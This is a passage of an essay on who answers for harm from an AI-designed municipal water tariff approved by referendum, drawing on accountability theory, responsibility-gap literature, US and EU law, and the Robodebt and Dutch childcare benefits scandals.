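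An auditor would still have to work out whom to question. Several people shaped the tariff, from the engineer who defined the score to the manager who picked the winner. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum, such as an auditor, can hold to account the whole organization, its head, any member for everything the organization did, or each person for their own part.

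It makes sense to seek refunds from the organization, because patients then don't have to prove whose mistake it was. Even a director who joined after the vote can be required to explain the bills. Blame should depend on what each person did. Holding every employee answerable for everything would treat a billing clerk like the manager, and Bovens thinks it suits only special cases, such as a cabinet that decides as a group.

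### Voters who answer to nobody

In a representative democracy, voters delegate authority to representatives, and it passes from them to ministers and officials. Each answers to the one before. Bovens observes that everyone in the middle of this chain is both an actor, who gives an account, and a forum, which receives one, while voters are only a forum. In a referendum, voters make the law themselves but still don't have to explain it to anyone. The secret ballot also prevents anyone from finding out who the 97,200 yes voters are.

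In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit argue that the secret ballot has a drawback. If votes were public, people who cared what their neighbors thought would have a reason to vote in a way they could defend. Brennan and Pettit cite John Stuart Mill, who thought that a vote should have no more to do with the voter's personal wishes than a juror's verdict does. They accept that open voting could lead to bribery and intimidation, but think many modern societies could prevent these without secrecy.

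That seems optimistic. People would mostly look up the votes of people they know, so a tenant might have to answer to a landlord and an employee to a boss. The patients would also gain little. Each yes voter had almost no effect on the result, and in version 4 none of them could have known about the penalty, so they could answer truthfully and completely that they wanted to save water.

Michele Giavazzi argues in *Citizens’ Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, that voters are still accountable to one another. By voting, people help answer a question about what their community should do, so they owe each other an answer based on justified beliefs. Giavazzi would consider requiring people to attend periodic training in political matters before they can vote, but warns that politicians might use it to exclude people.

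The duty behind that proposal is plausible even if one rejects the proposal, and a yes voter in version 1 who never looked at the price table may have breached it. But having this duty does not make voters accountable in Bovens's sense, since nobody can question them afterward. If the council could hand them its duty to answer for harm, that duty would disappear.

### Harm that nobody could predict

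There may also be cases in which nobody is to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. When an ordinary machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the operator is responsible because they could have predicted the behavior; otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible.

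Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the elevator had changed its settings since it was installed, and the building's operator did not control them. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

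The responsibility gap probably doesn't cover the dialysis bills under version 4 of the tariff. Nobody at the water company knew that the retrained model would penalize dialysis, but the staff didn't have to predict this mistake to know that retraining could cause mistakes. They could have run the old and new models on the same meter readings and looked at the households whose bills rose most. Someone who skips an easy check like this is careless, even if they couldn't have said beforehand what it would find. Matthias allows for something similar in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings. The gap is therefore limited to harm that reasonable checks would have missed.

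Some philosophers think that even a real gap of this kind is tolerable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse through no one's fault, and that people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They add that the risk to each person must be as low as possible, so reducing the total risk isn't enough. A tariff that reduced average hardship by concentrating it on 120 households would fail that test.

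Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. They also think that Matthias describes only one of four gaps, and that some of the four can arise without machine learning.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the tariff |
|---|---|---|
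| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Nobody could have foreseen what a retrained model did |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A billing clerk can't tell a patient why the bill tripled |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to a public forum | The developer keeps the model secret, so the council can't answer an auditor |
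| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and are able to | The engineer thinks that hardship is someone else's department |

A referendum does nothing to close the culpability gap, and it may widen the gap in active responsibility. The engineer can leave the voters to decide whether the tariff is acceptable, while the voters assume that the engineer has checked it, so each has a reason to do less than they would have done alone.

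Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single technical or legal fix to close all four gaps. An explainable model would help the clerk, but it wouldn't make the engineer care about dialysis. A law that made the company pay for every mistake would help the patients, but it might not get them an explanation. They favor "meaningful human control," which means designing the people, rules and machines together so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons. For the tariff, one such reason is that a household has a dialysis machine, and somebody has to be able to act on that.

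### Who pays for the refunds

Refunding the dialysis penalties, at $3,000 per affected household, would cost $360,000 a year, or $1.80 for each household in the city. If only the yes voters paid, it would be about $3.70 each, but the secret ballot makes it impossible to identify them. So people who voted no and people who didn't vote will have to contribute too.

The political theorist Avia Pasternak argues in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (2021) that people who act together share the benefits and also the duty to repair any wrong they do. This duty extends to members who opposed a decision but continued to play their part in the group. Citizens of a democracy play their part by paying taxes, obeying the law and voting, so they share the duty even when they are not to blame. Pasternak makes an exception for highly authoritarian states, whose citizens may have had no real choice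 about taking part.

In *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, a review of the book behind this argument, Collins explains that Pasternak turns to shared citizenship only after considering other ways to divide the cost, such as by blame or benefit. Collins doubts Pasternak's comparison between joining a group and placing a bet, in which people give up control and accept the result. Collins answers that people usually act together to gain control over things they couldn't influence alone, so it isn't obvious that they should pay when officials escape that control. Some citizens, such as members of oppressed minorities, may not be willing participants.

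Anna Stilz, another political theorist, has held two views on this. She first held that citizens of a democracy can be liable for what the state does because it acts on their behalf, even if they did nothing wrong. *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) objects that this could cover only wrongs that are unjustified but excusable, which the 2003 invasion of Iraq was not. The objection has little force in the invented city, where an honest mistake about dialysis would be unjustified but excusable.

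Stilz (2023), in *Are citizens culpable for state action?*, argues that most citizens of a representative democracy do deserve some blame, because they empower their representatives and then fail to oversee them or to object to particular wrongs. This argument is hard to apply to versions 3 and 4 of the tariff, in which residents see only their own bills. It would apply much better if a newspaper had reported the dialysis bills and residents had done nothing.

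A simpler argument for sharing the cost of the refunds is that the penalty lowered everyone else's bill by about the same $1.80, and the refund takes this gain back. It is fair to ask people who voted no to return money they should never have received, whether or not they share authorship of the tariff.

As Collins points out, cutting public services to pay compensation hurts the people who depend on them. And if taxpayers cover every mistake, the water company has little reason to avoid the next one, so the city should recover the money from the company when it has been careless.

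### What courts can do about a law the voters made

American courts can strike down a measure no matter how many people voted for it. In 1962 Colorado voters approved a legislative plan that gave thinly populated areas more than their share of state senate seats. The plan won about 64 percent of the vote and carried every county, and voters rejected a rival plan that would have based both chambers on population. The US Supreme Court struck down the approved plan in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly* (1964), holding that a majority cannot vote away an individual's right to an equal vote.

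This may help the dialysis patients less than it seems to. Federal courts generally uphold an economic rule if lawmakers could have had a rational reason for it, even one that a lawyer thought of later. Catching leaks is such a reason, so courts would probably uphold version 2 even though nobody had any reason for the 40-liter figure.

More specific laws might help. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled people, and an exemption for dialysis could be one. California's constitution limits water charges to the cost of providing the service. In 2015 an appeals court there struck down San Juan Capistrano's tiered water prices because the city had not shown that each tier's price matched its cost. A city that couldn't explain its night penalty would struggle to defend it under this rule, even if residents had voted for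 it, because a local vote can't override the state constitution.

Somebody also has to defend the measure in court. California's Proposition 8 banned same-sex marriage in 2008. When a federal judge struck it down, state officials declined to appeal, so its sponsors appealed. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the sponsors had no standing, which is the right to bring a case. They had no more at stake personally than any other supporter. They weren't agents of the state either, because nobody had elected them and nobody could remove them or control what they argued. California's courts do let sponsors defend their measures.

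The ruling lets officials get rid of a measure they dislike by not defending it in federal court. But the majority had a good point about accountability. If a residents' group had used a chatbot to produce the water tariff, its members might know more than anyone else about how they did it, but nobody could make them answer to the city for it.

When the wording of a measure is unclear, courts usually try to work out what the voters intended. The law professor Jane Schacter criticized this in *The Pursuit of "Popular Intent"* (1995). Many thousands of voters have no single intention, and few of them have read the text. Judges nevertheless look for the voters' intention in related statutes and earlier rulings, which hardly any voter consults, and pay little attention to the advertisements that voters did see.

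In version 1, a printed note explains that the penalty is aimed at leaks, so a sympathetic judge looking for intent might conclude that voters never meant to charge patients for dialysis. The judge would have less evidence of intent in version 2, because the search that produced the penalty had no aim that could clarify it. Version 3 has no clause about leaks to interpret. If an AI also wrote the official explanation afterward, a judge who relied on it could attribute to the voters a purpose that no person had.

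A vote can also make a mistake harder to correct. California's legislature needs another popular vote to amend a statute that voters adopted by initiative, unless the initiative itself allows amendment without one. Under a similar rule, a council that discovered the dialysis problem in March might have to keep charging the penalty until an election in November.

### When the software counts as a defective product

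In the European Union, patients may soon be able to sue the developer directly. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People who sue have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely.

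The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, except property and data used only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as an enormous water bill. If the system mistook dialysis for a leak and injured a patient by shutting off the water, the directive would cover the injury. A patient who skipped treatments to avoid the penalty would have a much harder case.

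Manufacturers remain liable for defects that come from later updates or continued learning, as long as the updates or learning are under their control. For injuries, this resolves much of Matthias's worry, because a developer can't escape liability by pointing out that the model has changed since the sale. But a manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. In versions 1 and 2, voters wrote the penalty into law, so a developer whose software applied it could try this defense. The defense would be weaker in version 3, where the law requires a model but doesn't require it to penalize anyone. This defense is one way a vote could shift liability away from the developer.

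### Two scandals without a referendum

Two governments have had to answer for automated policies that no popular vote had approved. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's incomes over the year. If someone earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits, averaging gave them an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government claimed about 1.7 billion dollars from more than 400,000 people in this way.

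Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this. The scheme collapsed in 2019 after a court challenge, and a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023. It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister when the plan was drawn up and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He denied this. No minister resigned over the scheme. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department running it, resigned from a later defense post within weeks of the report. A separate inquiry found that 12 officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but those who had already left could not be punished. The government repaid about 750 million dollars and paid 112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million.

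In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats and made them repay childcare benefits. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs could lose the benefit for the whole year and owe tens of thousands of euros. The authority used a risk model trained on past cases to help choose which applications to check, and lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's risk score.

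A parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the whole government resigned a month later. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. The state offered victims at least 30,000 euros each. Two months after the resignation, voters again made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest in parliament, and he stayed in office until 2024. The election was mostly about other issues, including the pandemic, as skeptics of electoral accountability would expect.

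Australia has no procedure for passing ordinary laws by popular vote. If it had one, and voters had approved a law allowing income averaging, Robodebt would not have had its main legal defect. The debts would have been just as inaccurate, but people would have had a much weaker claim to get their money back. Ministers could still have been asked what they had told voters about the errors, but they could have answered any other question by pointing to the vote.

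A vote would have protected the policy less in the Netherlands, because equality and data protection law would still have applied to the use of citizenship. But it could have made the harsh repayment rule harder to fix. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned its own strict reading of the law, which would have been difficult if voters had approved a text that spelled the rule out. The ministers would also have been less likely to resign, since they could have said they were carrying out the voters' decision.

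### Terms a city could put on the ballot

A city that wants a popular vote without these effects can write duties into the measure. It could begin by naming a sponsor who adopts the AI's choices as their own, defends them during the campaign and answers the council auditor's questions for some years afterward. This would also help with version 2, because few people would agree to sponsor a number they couldn't explain. The sponsor could become a scapegoat, however. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. The sponsor therefore needs the power to suspend a charge as well as the duty to explain it.

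A duty to monitor would have helped the patients soonest. A monthly list of the 500 largest bill increases probably would have revealed the 120 households with a problem, which the average bill would not have. Someone would have to call the households on the list and report what they learned. In version 4, the company should make the same list for each retrained model before using it. No one needs to understand how the model works to do any of this.

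An expiry date makes the council explain the tariff again when it asks voters to renew it, but on its own this is slow. With a five-year limit, a patient could pay 15,000 dollars in penalties before the tariff expired, and most voters might then renew it without having heard about dialysis. Expiry dates are more useful for the retrained models in version 4, where permission to use each new model could expire after a year unless an independent tester had approved it.

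A compensation fund would pay people without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault, so it would help with any real responsibility gap. A charge of 2 dollars per household would raise 400,000 dollars a year, enough to refund the dialysis penalties. But the fund could also make it easier for the city to leave the mistake in place. The city could prevent that by requiring a public review whenever several people filed claims for the same reason.

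The measure should also say how the council can correct it. Some California initiatives let the legislature amend them, but only within limits. Proposition 103, Ralph Nader's 1988 insurance measure, allows amendments that further its purposes and pass by a two-thirds vote, and in 1995 the state's supreme court struck down one that didn't further them. Proposition 22, a 2020 measure on drivers for app-based companies, requires a seven-eighths vote in each house to amend it. Strict limits protect voters from legislators who want to undo their decision, as Missouri's did with its redistricting formula, but they also make mistakes harder to correct.

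For the tariff, the council could have the power to reduce or suspend a charge immediately, while any new charge would need another popular vote. That would have let the council end the dialysis penalty at its next meeting. It would also let the council do favors, such as exempting golf courses and leaving households to make up the difference. A cap on the total value of exemptions would limit this, and a fairly low cap would still leave room for the $360,000 a year for dialysis.
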